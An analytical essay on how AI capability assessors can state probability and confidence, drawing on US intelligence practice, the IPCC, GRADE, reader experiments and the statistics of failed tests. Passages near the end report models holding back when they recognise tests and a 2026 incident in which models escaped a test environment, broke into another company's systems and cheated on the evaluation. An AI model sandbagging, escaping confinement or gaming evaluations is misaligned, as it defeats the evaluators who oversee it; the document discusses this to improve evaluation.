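US intelligence agencies tried something similar much earlier. In the 1970s, senior Pentagon officials complained about phrases such as "it is believed". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency began adding two ratings to some of its reports in January 1976. A percentage gave the probability that a judgement was correct, and a letter from A to C gave the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters. The agency dropped the letters and kept using the percentages until at least August 1977. The practice died out after the officials who had pushed for it left.

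Confidence levels remained uncommon until the early 2000s, and even then analysts seldom defined them. A notorious example is the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which gave the joint view of the US intelligence agencies. Its summary, *Key Judgments* (2002), as reprinted by the Parliament of Australia, opened by stating without qualification that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". Elsewhere in the summary, the wording varied. The chances were "even" that Iraq's biological weapons programme included smallpox, Iraq "probably" had genetically engineered agents, and the analysts had "low confidence" in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons.

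The analysts had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles. Rating confidence separately did not prevent the error, because the same people who had misread the evidence also rated their confidence. The report's layout did not help either, since the objections appeared in a two-paragraph box after 42 paragraphs supporting the main conclusions (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012, *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*).

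The failure made confidence levels much more common. In a 2004 law, Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed "uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". A commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had not adequately stated the basis for their most critical judgements or the assumptions behind them. The National Intelligence Council soon began to include a box in its estimates that defined the confidence levels. In the box Marchio reproduces, high confidence generally meant that the information was high-quality or that the question allowed a solid answer. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible, but not good enough or corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence meant that the information was questionable or fragmentary, or that analysts had serious concerns about the sources.

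Analysts did not always use the terms as defined. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme included the box, but Friedman and Zeckhauser found that its key judgements used "confidence" 19 times to express how probable a claim was. None of the judgements gave both a probability and a confidence level. For instance, the analysts wrote that they had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme. A reader could not tell whether this meant a 20% or a 60% chance that Iran was pursuing a weapon. Earlier estimates had similar problems. Of 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994, only 16 expressed any probability in numbers, and 200 considered only one possible outcome.

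In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe the discussions, drawing on several published accounts. The leader of the CIA team put the probability that bin Laden was there as high as 95%. Most of the others put it near 80%, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%, and a few went as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

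Morell later said that everyone had been looking at the same intelligence. He thought their probabilities differed because of their past experience, which in his case included the Iraq estimate. The lowest figure came from a "red team" told to argue against the evidence, so it wasn't a neutral estimate. The president could not see any of this in the percentages. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the advisers should have weighed one another's credibility first and then given him a single probability, for the reasons in the previous section. They think the advisers should also have told him how much that probability might change if he waited for more intelligence.

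A single figure would have been easier to use but would have hidden how far the advisers disagreed. The IPCC's method preserves that information by rating agreement separately from evidence. An adviser could have done the same by saying "about 70%, but we differ widely on how to read the courier's phone call". Bin Laden turned out to be there, but that doesn't settle who had judged the evidence best, because the outcome is compatible with an estimate of 40% as well as one of 95%.

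### Directive 203 and its critics

After senior readers complained about confusing confidence statements, the deputy director of national intelligence for integration, Robert Cardillo, told analysts in 2013 to put probability and confidence in separate statements. The rule became part of Directive 203 in 2015. A report that uses a confidence level, such as "high confidence", "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence. The climate sensitivity finding combines them three times, which this rule would prohibit.

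The directive requires analysts to indicate and explain both the probability of an event and their confidence in the basis for the judgement. They may base that confidence on their logic, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic. They should also explain what makes them uncertain, how far a judgement depends on assumptions, and which developments would change it. If a judgement differs from an earlier published one, they must explain the change. The directive defines seven probability bands, but it does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. It also describes confidence inconsistently, in one passage as confidence in "the basis for this judgment" and in another as confidence in the judgement itself.

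This gap is a main complaint in a National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024), with information up to April 2019. The paper found that most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them emphasised source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most products. One analyst had suggested that they were using one scale to express ideas that needed at least two. Agencies were still issuing new instructions in December 2018, nearly four years after the directive.

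The paper proposes four options: write better guidance, rebuild the idea of confidence levels, replace them with something else, or do nothing. It calls for more research before choosing. The paper relies on internal documents and online discussions among analysts, and it doesn't measure whether confidence levels improved or harmed decisions. But it shows that a decade of revised instructions had not produced a shared meaning for them.

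The paper also uses two invented examples to show that probability and confidence are not independent. An analyst can reasonably say, with moderate confidence, that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow". But it makes no sense to say, with low confidence, that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", because analysts with poor evidence should not be almost certain. The paper calls the two ratings "separate but not separable". Analysts use much the same facts to set both, so a report that gives an extreme probability with low confidence needs an explanation.

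### A third system, from medicine

Many medical organisations use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) when they write treatment guidelines. For each outcome, such as deaths or side effects, reviewers rate their certainty in the estimated effect of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials traditionally start at "high" and observational studies at "low". Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs that unfavourable results went unpublished, or indirect evidence, such as a trial on younger patients than the guideline covers. They can raise it for a few reasons, including a very large effect. Reviewers report the size of the effect separately from their certainty, so they can say that a drug reduces deaths by a tenth and that the certainty of this estimate is low. Compared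 with the IPCC's method, GRADE gives reviewers a fixed starting point and a list of reasons to lower the rating, although they still have to judge how serious each flaw is.

| System | Subject of the rating | Who rates | Scale | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Findings drawn from published research | Volunteer teams of scientists | Five confidence levels and a set of probability terms | Authors interpret the scales differently, and governments contest the wording |
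| US intelligence | Judgements about events, and the basis for them | Agency analysts | Three confidence levels and seven probability bands | Analysts used "confidence" to mean probability, and agencies disagreed on criteria |
| GRADE | The estimated effect of a treatment on one outcome | Reviewers and guideline panels | Four levels of certainty, alongside the estimated effect | Reviewers can disagree about how serious a flaw is |

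### What carries over to AI testing

Some of these practices would take an AI developer almost no effort. Assessors could follow the directive's rule and state probability and confidence in separate sentences, for example: "It is very unlikely (5 to 20%) that this model would significantly help a novice make a weapon. Our confidence is low, because we had four days and ran no practical trial." They could write down their individual estimates before discussing them, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They could also give what the IPCC calls a traceable account, which describes the evidence and how they weighed it, so that outsiders can find any step they disagree with.

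The duty to explain changes would also help. With a defined scale, Anthropic could have said in August 2026 whether its confidence about automated research had dropped from high to moderate or from moderate to low.

GRADE's list of deductions may be the best model for rating the evidence. Assessors of AI capabilities could start a controlled trial with novices at "high" and a set of multiple-choice tests at "low", then lower the rating one level for weak elicitation, or for using harmless tasks that only loosely resemble the dangerous ones. The starting points would be open to argument, but readers could see why the assessors chose "low".

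The IPCC's reliance on agreement is harder to apply to AI assessments. For climate sensitivity, the IPCC could compare recent warming, climate models and evidence from the distant past. These methods have different weaknesses, so agreement among them adds confidence. Someone assessing an AI model may have three automated tests that the same team ran on the same version of the model with the same prompts. If the model was refusing or the prompts were poor, all three will give low scores, and their agreement adds little. A test by an outside group with its own methods would add more.

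AI evaluators also have much less to build on. A climate study from twenty years ago may still be relevant today, but developers replace their models within months, and results from one model apply only partly to the next. SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the IPCC's rules, assessors with limited evidence and low agreement would state neither a probability nor a confidence level. That works for a panel that can wait for the next report, but not for a developer that has to decide whether to release a model. ODNI tells intelligence analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and that rule suits AI assessments better. Because the evidence is limited, AI reports also shouldn't adopt the IPCC's convention that a missing confidence level means high confidence.

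Foreign governments, unlike the climate, behave differently when they are being watched, so intelligence analysts must consider "possible denial and deception", among other factors, when they describe their sources. An AI model may also recognise a test and perform below its ability, so assessors should treat a reassuring result somewhat as an analyst treats a reassuring statement from a foreign official. Assessors have an advantage over the analyst because they can repeat the test under different conditions and train the model further to see what it can do. If they suspect that a model is hiding an ability, then under Dethier's rule they should raise their probability that the model has it.

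The Sylvania example also provides a check for AI reports. If assessors write that a model "almost certainly cannot" help a novice, but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests only on weak tests, it is as incoherent as the invasion forecast. A very low probability of actual harm can still be justified when tests are weak if something else, such as strong safeguards, keeps it low. The assessors should then state that reason and rate the evidence for it.

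Neither set of probability terms is precise enough for catastrophes. The lowest American band runs from 1 to 5%, and the lowest IPCC band covers everything below 1%. On the IPCC scale, a one in 200 chance of a catastrophe and a one in a million chance are both "exceptionally unlikely", but a developer might reasonably withhold a model over the first and release it despite the second. Assessors need to state probabilities this low as numbers.

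## Experiments on readers: can people use two ratings?

A separate confidence rating is useful only if readers can tell it apart from the probability. In experiments, people have used the two ratings separately when a report explained what the confidence referred to. When they saw only a label, such as "low confidence", they tended to adjust the probability in response.

### Three parts of confidence

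Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), argue that the word "confidence" covers three different things, which can vary independently.

Reliability of the evidence is how far a judgement depends on facts about the case rather than on prior assumptions. A doctor may tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it, or because a long series of tests found no sign of it. Only the tests provide evidence about this patient. A developer who considers a new model safe because the last five were safe is likewise relying on a prior assumption rather than on tests of the new model.

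Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest measuring reliability by asking what the analyst would now believe if they had started with no opinion. Suppose assessors expect from earlier models that about 5% of novices will complete a laboratory step, a belief they represent as Beta(1, 19). They test ten novices and none succeeds, so their estimate falls to 1/30, or 3.3%. Someone who had started by treating every success rate as equally plausible (Beta(1, 1)) would now estimate 1/12, or 8.3%. The assessors' low estimate therefore depends heavily on their starting point. If they had tested 200 novices and seen five successes, the two estimates would be 2.7% and 3.0%, and the starting point would hardly matter.

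The range of reasonable opinion is how widely plausible estimates differ. Climate scientists can base their estimates on detailed simulations and still disagree, because they use different models and data. An analyst with strong preconceptions may see no room for disagreement even though the evidence is thin.

Responsiveness to new information, which Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed in their earlier paper, is how much the estimate might change with further study. This depends on how much time and money the decision maker will spend. British intelligence assessors use confidence partly in this sense. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* says that a confidence statement can explain how open a judgement is to change.

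A briefing in 2007 shows why the distinctions matter. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was obviously part of a weapons programme. But he gave the judgement with low confidence because analysts could not find the other parts of such a programme. Bush had said he would strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack. Hayden's combination of near certainty and low confidence made sense because the certainty came from background knowledge and "low confidence" referred to missing evidence, but the label alone would not have told Bush that. The National Intelligence University paper calls the same combination nonsensical in its Sylvania example. The categories are also hard to apply. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in one passage that the analysts had no reliable evidence about al-Kibar, and in another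 that they had more reliable evidence than the analysts who studied bin Laden's compound.

### Two experiments with the three parts

Friedman and Zeckhauser first tested the scheme on 223 officials taking a mid-career course at the National War College. Most were American military officers, about a third were civilians, and 12% were officers from other countries. Each official read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and restrictions on air travel after a reported plot.

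Friedman and Zeckhauser randomly varied four details of the hostage scenario. Analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. They had either little reliable evidence or a lot, disagreed either significantly or minimally, and thought further investigation either could change their estimate substantially or would not. The officials then rated, on seven-point scales, whether decision makers should approve the operation, whether they should gather more information first, and whether acting would be ethically problematic or hard to defend in public.

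Each of the four details affected at least two of these answers. Probability, disagreement and responsiveness had statistically significant effects on support for the operation, while reliability narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness affected the officials' willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected any other answer, as Friedman and Zeckhauser had predicted. The table gives the average support for waiting, out of 7.

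| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analysts disagree significantly** | 5.32 | 5.01 | 0.31 |
| **Analysts disagree minimally** | 5.19 | 4.31 | 0.88 |

The largest difference, 0.88 points, is about half a standard deviation. Disagreement among the analysts made officials more inclined to wait even when the analysts expected to learn nothing more. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a reasonable rule, but waiting achieves little if nobody expects to learn anything. The officials may have wanted the analysts to settle their disagreement through debate.

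Friedman and Zeckhauser did not ask the officials for their own estimates of the chance that the hostages were there, so we can't tell whether some read "little reliable evidence" as a reason to lower the 75%. That would also have changed their support for the raid. The effect of responsiveness is better evidence that the officials distinguished confidence from probability, because it was concentrated on the question about waiting.

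For the second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant gave probability estimates for ten of twenty forecasting questions about politics. For each estimate, they then rated, on five-point scales, whether they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether further study could change their own answer.

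Participants gave all three parts the same rating in only 17% of forecasts. In 25%, the ratings differed by at least three points. The differences also depended on the question. Participants said they had unusually little reliable information about whether al-Qaeda's leader would be killed or captured, and they considered a forecast of President Obama's approval rating unusually open to disagreement. After Friedman and Zeckhauser controlled for how certain each forecast was and for the other two ratings, 65% of the remaining differences between questions were statistically significant.

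This is good evidence that untrained people can grasp the distinctions. It is weaker evidence that they would draw them unprompted, since asking people three separate questions encourages them to give three different answers. With about 500 answers to each question, even small differences can be statistically significant.

### What happens with labels

The main objection to a second rating comes from Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*. They ran two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants, to test whether people treat terms such as "likely" as independent of terms such as "low confidence". The first experiment included 41 intelligence analysts. Both analysts and laypeople consistently conflated the two kinds of term.

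In principle, lower confidence should widen the range of probabilities that a reader infers without moving its centre. In these experiments, the confidence terms moved the centre more than they changed the width. Suppose a report puts a claim at 70%, and a reader takes "high confidence" to mean 65 to 75%. "Low confidence" should then suggest something like 50 to 90%. A reader who conflates the two ratings might instead infer 45 to 65%, a lower probability than the analyst intended.

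Such readers can be partly defended, because people who already have an opinion should give a poorly supported estimate less weight and stay closer to what they believed before, which can move the centre of their own estimate. But Irwin and Mandel's participants were inferring what the terms conveyed, and readers need to get that right before they decide how far to believe the estimate.

Experts on climate change make a similar mistake with their own scale. For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues conducted a survey in 2018 of contributors to the IPCC's sixth round of reports. The survey received 346 visits, though many people skipped questions. The experts gave the probability range they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high or medium confidence. The official range for a term is the same at every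 confidence level, but the experts' ranges were about three percentage points wider with medium confidence than with high, and both ends were closer to 50%. For "likely", half of the ranges fell within the official one when confidence was high, but only 18% did when it was medium. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%.

Readers of AI reports who shift probabilities toward the middle when they see "medium confidence" will err on the side of caution if a danger is rated "very unlikely", but will discount a warning if it is rated "likely". A reader who takes low confidence to mean low probability would regard a badly tested model as safer than a well-tested one.

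The survey also suggests that experts in different fields adopt a shared scale to different degrees. Among physical scientists, 87% were familiar with the IPCC's guidance and 81% followed it always or very frequently, though only 16 answered, so 87% is 14 people. Among engineers, 64% were familiar with it and half followed it that often. When choosing a confidence level, the experts gave somewhat more weight to evidence than to agreement. Only 3% declined to choose a level when evidence and agreement were both high, compared with 14% when the evidence was robust but agreement was low. One expert objected that evidence and agreement could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement", much as Friedman and Zeckhauser argue. An AI assessment may involve virologists, security engineers and machine learning researchers, who could differ just as much in how they use a scale.

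### Putting numbers beside the words

Readers also misunderstand the probability terms themselves. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes an experiment in which 119 CIA analysts listed the phrases they used for probabilities and matched them to the chances of a spinner landing on red. They used 170 different phrases between them.

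An official scale only partly solves this. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey that Budescu and his colleagues ran in 24 countries, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group could consult the official table of terms. The other group saw the range inside the sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below gives the share of estimates that fell within the official range.

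| Term | Official range | Words, with a separate table | Words and numbers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

Putting numbers in the sentence raised the share from 27% to 40% on average. The numbers helped most with the extreme terms, which matter most for catastrophic risks. Still, most readers who saw "greater than 90%" gave an estimate of 90% or less. In every country, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the authors had intended.

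N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft the IPCC's 2014 summary on mitigation, saw no need to change the terms. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had raised a serious objection. The survey did test the public and not ministers, but people who misread a term seldom realise it, so they have no reason to object. Kause and colleagues' results also weaken his defence, since even contributors to IPCC reports often gave ranges that didn't match the official ones.

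Another approach is to fit the scale to the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built two scales from the meanings that about 340 Americans gave to the four terms, then tested them on the British and Australian answers from the same international survey. Roughly 40 to 50% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the IPCC's. Some of that gain comes from wider ranges for the extreme terms. "Very likely" covers 75 to 100% on one of the scales. "Very unlikely" covers 0 to 15% on both, which makes it even less useful than the IPCC's version for describing the probability of a catastrophe.

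It may be simpler to drop the probability terms and give only numbers. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 online participants read a hypothetical intelligence assessment that used NATO's probability terms, the matching numerical ranges, or both. Readers' interpretations matched the standard significantly better when they saw the ranges, with or without the words. Most of Irwin and Mandel's participants, including most of the analysts, also found numbers more informative than words, although the analysts were about evenly split on which they preferred.

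Numbers also make errors in judgement easier to find and correct. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they were overconfident in much the same way as the general public. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

On present evidence, the best option for the confidence rating is to replace the label with short statements about each part. Instead of "unlikely, low confidence", assessors could write: "We put the probability at 5 to 20%. We ran no practical trial. Two of our six reviewers would put it above 20%, and a month of tests with novices could double our estimate." The officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment responded sensibly to similar statements, although the experiment did not compare them with labels. Moving the label into its own sentence, as the American directive requires,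 is probably not enough, since that rule did not end the confusion.

### The effect on trust

Developers may worry that admitting how weak their evidence is will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw either a numerical range or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

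Across the four online experiments, a numerical range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the source, but the verbal statement reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations. The pattern held for migration statistics, a contested subject, whatever people's views on immigration. The fifth experiment involved 1,531 readers of an unemployment article on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, but did not significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

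Some loss of trust in an uncertain figure is appropriate, so these results are reassuring mainly about trust in the source. A range may preserve trust partly because some readers overlook what it implies. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a follow-up with about 2,300 participants, found that people who saw a range around a current figure rated the figure no more uncertain than people who saw no range (3.70 against 3.72), while those who read a verbal statement of uncertainty rated it 4.54. Readers may also notice uncertainty without taking in how much there is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", readers' ratings of the uncertainty did not change significantly. If the same is true of confidence levels, many readers will miss the difference between "low" and "moderate".

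These experiments were about hostages, climate change and official statistics, and readers may respond differently to a company reporting on its own AI model than to a national statistics office. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning policymakers to read the same finding about a dangerous AI capability with a probability alone, with a probability and a confidence label, or with a probability and short statements about the evidence, the disagreement and what further tests could change. They would then ask the policymakers what probability and range the report conveyed, and whether to release the model, restrict it or wait for more tests.

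## What a failed test can show: sample size and coverage

Assessors who report that a model is probably not dangerous usually rely on tests that the model failed. A model that succeeds only occasionally may fail every time if it gets too few attempts. Running more attempts can solve that problem, but it doesn't help if the test would miss the capability no matter how often assessors ran it.

### Zero successes in *n* attempts

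Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task *n* times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With any higher rate, the model would have had a better than 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

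| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Medical researchers often use the approximation 3/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies the exact formula to small drug trials. Up to 31% of patients may permanently lose some hearing after initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That is a modest claim, and seven patients are far too few to show that the treatment prevents hearing loss.

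*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the limit to software that detects AI-written text, points out that the limit does not give the probability that the true rate is lower. An analyst needs a prior to calculate that probability. A low success rate per attempt also does not guarantee safety. At a success rate of 1%, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, although they would still have to recognise which answer worked.

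The formula is also valid only if the attempts are independent, but test questions often come in families that share a template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 questions are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1.0% to roughly 3.3%.

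Developers seldom publish enough to make this correction. In nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one result reported with both the number of harmful responses and the exact total. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts were flagged for Claude 2, an early model, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many were harmful. Readers could therefore calculate the rate of flagged prompts but not the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate a user would encounter.

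### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, turns this reasoning into a formal test. Assessors choose a safety threshold and presume that the model's success rate is at or above it. They reject this presumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be improbable if its true rate were at the threshold. The test is one-sided because the assessors only want to show that the rate is below the threshold.

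For a threshold of 5%, zero successes in 59 attempts would be enough, but zero in 20 would not, because the upper limit would then be 13.9%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

Power is the chance that a test will support a conclusion when that conclusion is true. A test of 59 attempts that allows no successes has low power. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well below the threshold, would pass only 55% of the time. Assessors who want a fair test need to run more attempts and allow an occasional success.

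Assessors can save some of those attempts by checking the results as they go. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. Suppose assessors want to distinguish a success rate of 2% from one of 10%. They keep a running ratio of the results' probability under the 2% rate to their probability under the 10% rate. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each success divides it by 5. If they clear the model once the ratio reaches 20, a model with a 10% rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being cleared. Thirty-six failures in a row are enough to clear a model, and each success adds about 19 attempts. A fixed test that tolerates three successes would need 76 attempts to give the same protection. Assessors must choose the stopping rule in advance, because the ordinary formula no longer holds if they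 stop when the results look good.

Testing many capabilities creates more chances to clear a model wrongly. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, each test is allowed 0.5% instead of 5%, and the number of attempts required rises from 59 to 104. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on uplift studies, instead recommends lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to tests with different starting assumptions. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presume that the model is capable, so a stricter standard makes it harder to declare the model safe, whereas uplift studies usually presume that the model makes no difference, so a stricter standard makes it harder to detect a danger. The paper also recommends following a result of "no significant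 difference" with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can exclude every effect large enough to matter.

Simply repeating a test is an impractical way to rule out rare harms. Kaur calculates that assessors need about 30,000 clean attempts to rule out a rate of one in 10,000, and about 300,000 for one in 100,000. Better tests can provide far more evidence per trial. Suppose a team of experts would get a harmful result from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. Suppose also that a dangerous model would respond harmfully to one fixed prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable one to one in 2,000. A single failed campaign by the team would then be as strong evidence as roughly 4,400 clean responses to fixed prompts. The campaign counts as one trial, even if the experts sent a hundred messages, because each message depended on the last.

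### The miss rate

The miss rate is the probability that a test fails to show a capability the model has. Suppose assessors start with a 20% probability that a model is capable, and that an incapable model always fails. If the miss rate is *m*, then after a failed test

P(capable) = 0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8).

This gives 2.4% for a miss rate of 10%, 11.1% for 50% and 18.4% for 90%. At a 90% miss rate, the assessors learn almost nothing from the failure. If they consider the three miss rates equally likely, their combined probability is 11.1%, the same as if they knew the rate was 50%.

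As with the novice trials earlier, the single figure is enough for a decision today but doesn't show whether further study could change it. If the developer's policy permits release only below 5%, learning that the miss rate is 10% would reverse the decision. Assessors who already know the rate is 50% would gain nothing from measuring it again.

The figure also doesn't show what would happen if the assessors ran the test again. The model might fail by chance, independently on each run, or a flaw in the test might make it fail every time.

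| Miss rate | P(capable) after one failure | After ten failures, if misses are independent | After ten failures, if one flaw causes every miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | almost 0% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 0.02% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 8.0% | 18.4% |
| One of the three, equally likely | 11.1% | 2.8% | 11.1% |

A reader who saw only "11.1%" and assumed independent misses at a rate of 50% would expect ten failures to reduce the probability to 0.02%. If the assessors are unsure of the miss rate, the correct probability is 2.8%, more than a hundred times higher, because a long run of failures is also a sign of a poor test. If the test has a flaw that hides the capability, repeating it adds no evidence about whether the model has that capability. The zero-success bound has the same limitation. After 300 failures, its limit of 1.0% applies only to the success rate under the test's conditions,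 not to what the model could do under others.

Assessors can estimate a miss rate by running the test on models they know have the capability, which Kaur calls a positive control. A developer might train a copy of a model specifically for the dangerous task and see whether the test catches it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish how often their tests catch them. The zero-success bound applies here too, so a test that catches all 20 of 20 capable models could still have a miss rate as high as 13.9%. The control must also resemble the model under test. If the real model recognises tests and holds back while the control does not, the measured miss rate will be too low.

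### What the tests leave out

Coverage is the share of the relevant routes to harm, conditions and users that the tests represent. Gaps in coverage raise the miss rate directly. Suppose a capable model could exploit only one of ten routes to a certain harm, and the assessors don't know which. If they have perfect tests for four of the routes and none for the other six, their miss rate is 60%. If the model fails on all four, the probability that it is capable falls only from 20% to 13%, and repeating those tests cannot lower it further.

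The list of routes is rarely complete. Assessors can consult records of past incidents, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that voluntary databases may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. Models can also find routes that nobody planned for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Presumably no task required an escape, but CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that the models obtained information at Hugging Face that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

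Even on a route they know about, assessors often cannot test the harmful act itself, so they use a proxy task, a safer or simpler substitute. For instance, nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of testing instead whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. A failure on the proxy is reassuring only if the real task requires the same skill. An amateur might do badly on the multiple-choice test and still succeed at the real task by sending the model photographs of each failed experiment and asking what went wrong.

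Extrapolating from the tested cases also has mathematical limits. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski work out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* when a finite set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. The tests can sometimes support a claim about average performance in several environments, if the environments overlap enough. Testers who see only inputs and outputs generally cannot certify a claim that must hold in every case, even for fairly simple systems. If a system behaves differently on one secret input, for example, testers who never try that input cannot distinguish the system from an ordinary one.

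Most tests are also much shorter than the projects they represent. METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 50% of the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) took people eight hours or more, whereas a weapons project could take months. A short test can understate a model's ability by giving it no chance to learn from mistakes, as a patient user would, or overstate it by sparing the model the confusion of a long project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported internally and 41 times Google's. If real work is that much harder than the test tasks, passing them is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, and failing them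 is stronger evidence of safety.

A test can greatly underestimate a model's capabilities if the elicitation is weak. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one evaluation and 71% with better tools. Ziosi and colleagues note that most assessments test one model at a time, although users increasingly run several together. They also note that few studies involve a representative number of human participants.

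### When models stop failing

A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails. The biology tests that developers used for this purpose began to saturate years ago. LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory research questions, appeared in July 2024. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about correcting errors in lab instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Assessors can no longer use a saturated test to argue that a model is safe, though saturation doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

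METR had the same trouble with its longest tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated task length of 12 hours, with an upper limit of 60. The range was wide because the model could do all but about a dozen of the tasks. In a reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, METR staff wrote that models had partly saturated one set of replacement tasks while its developers were still building it.

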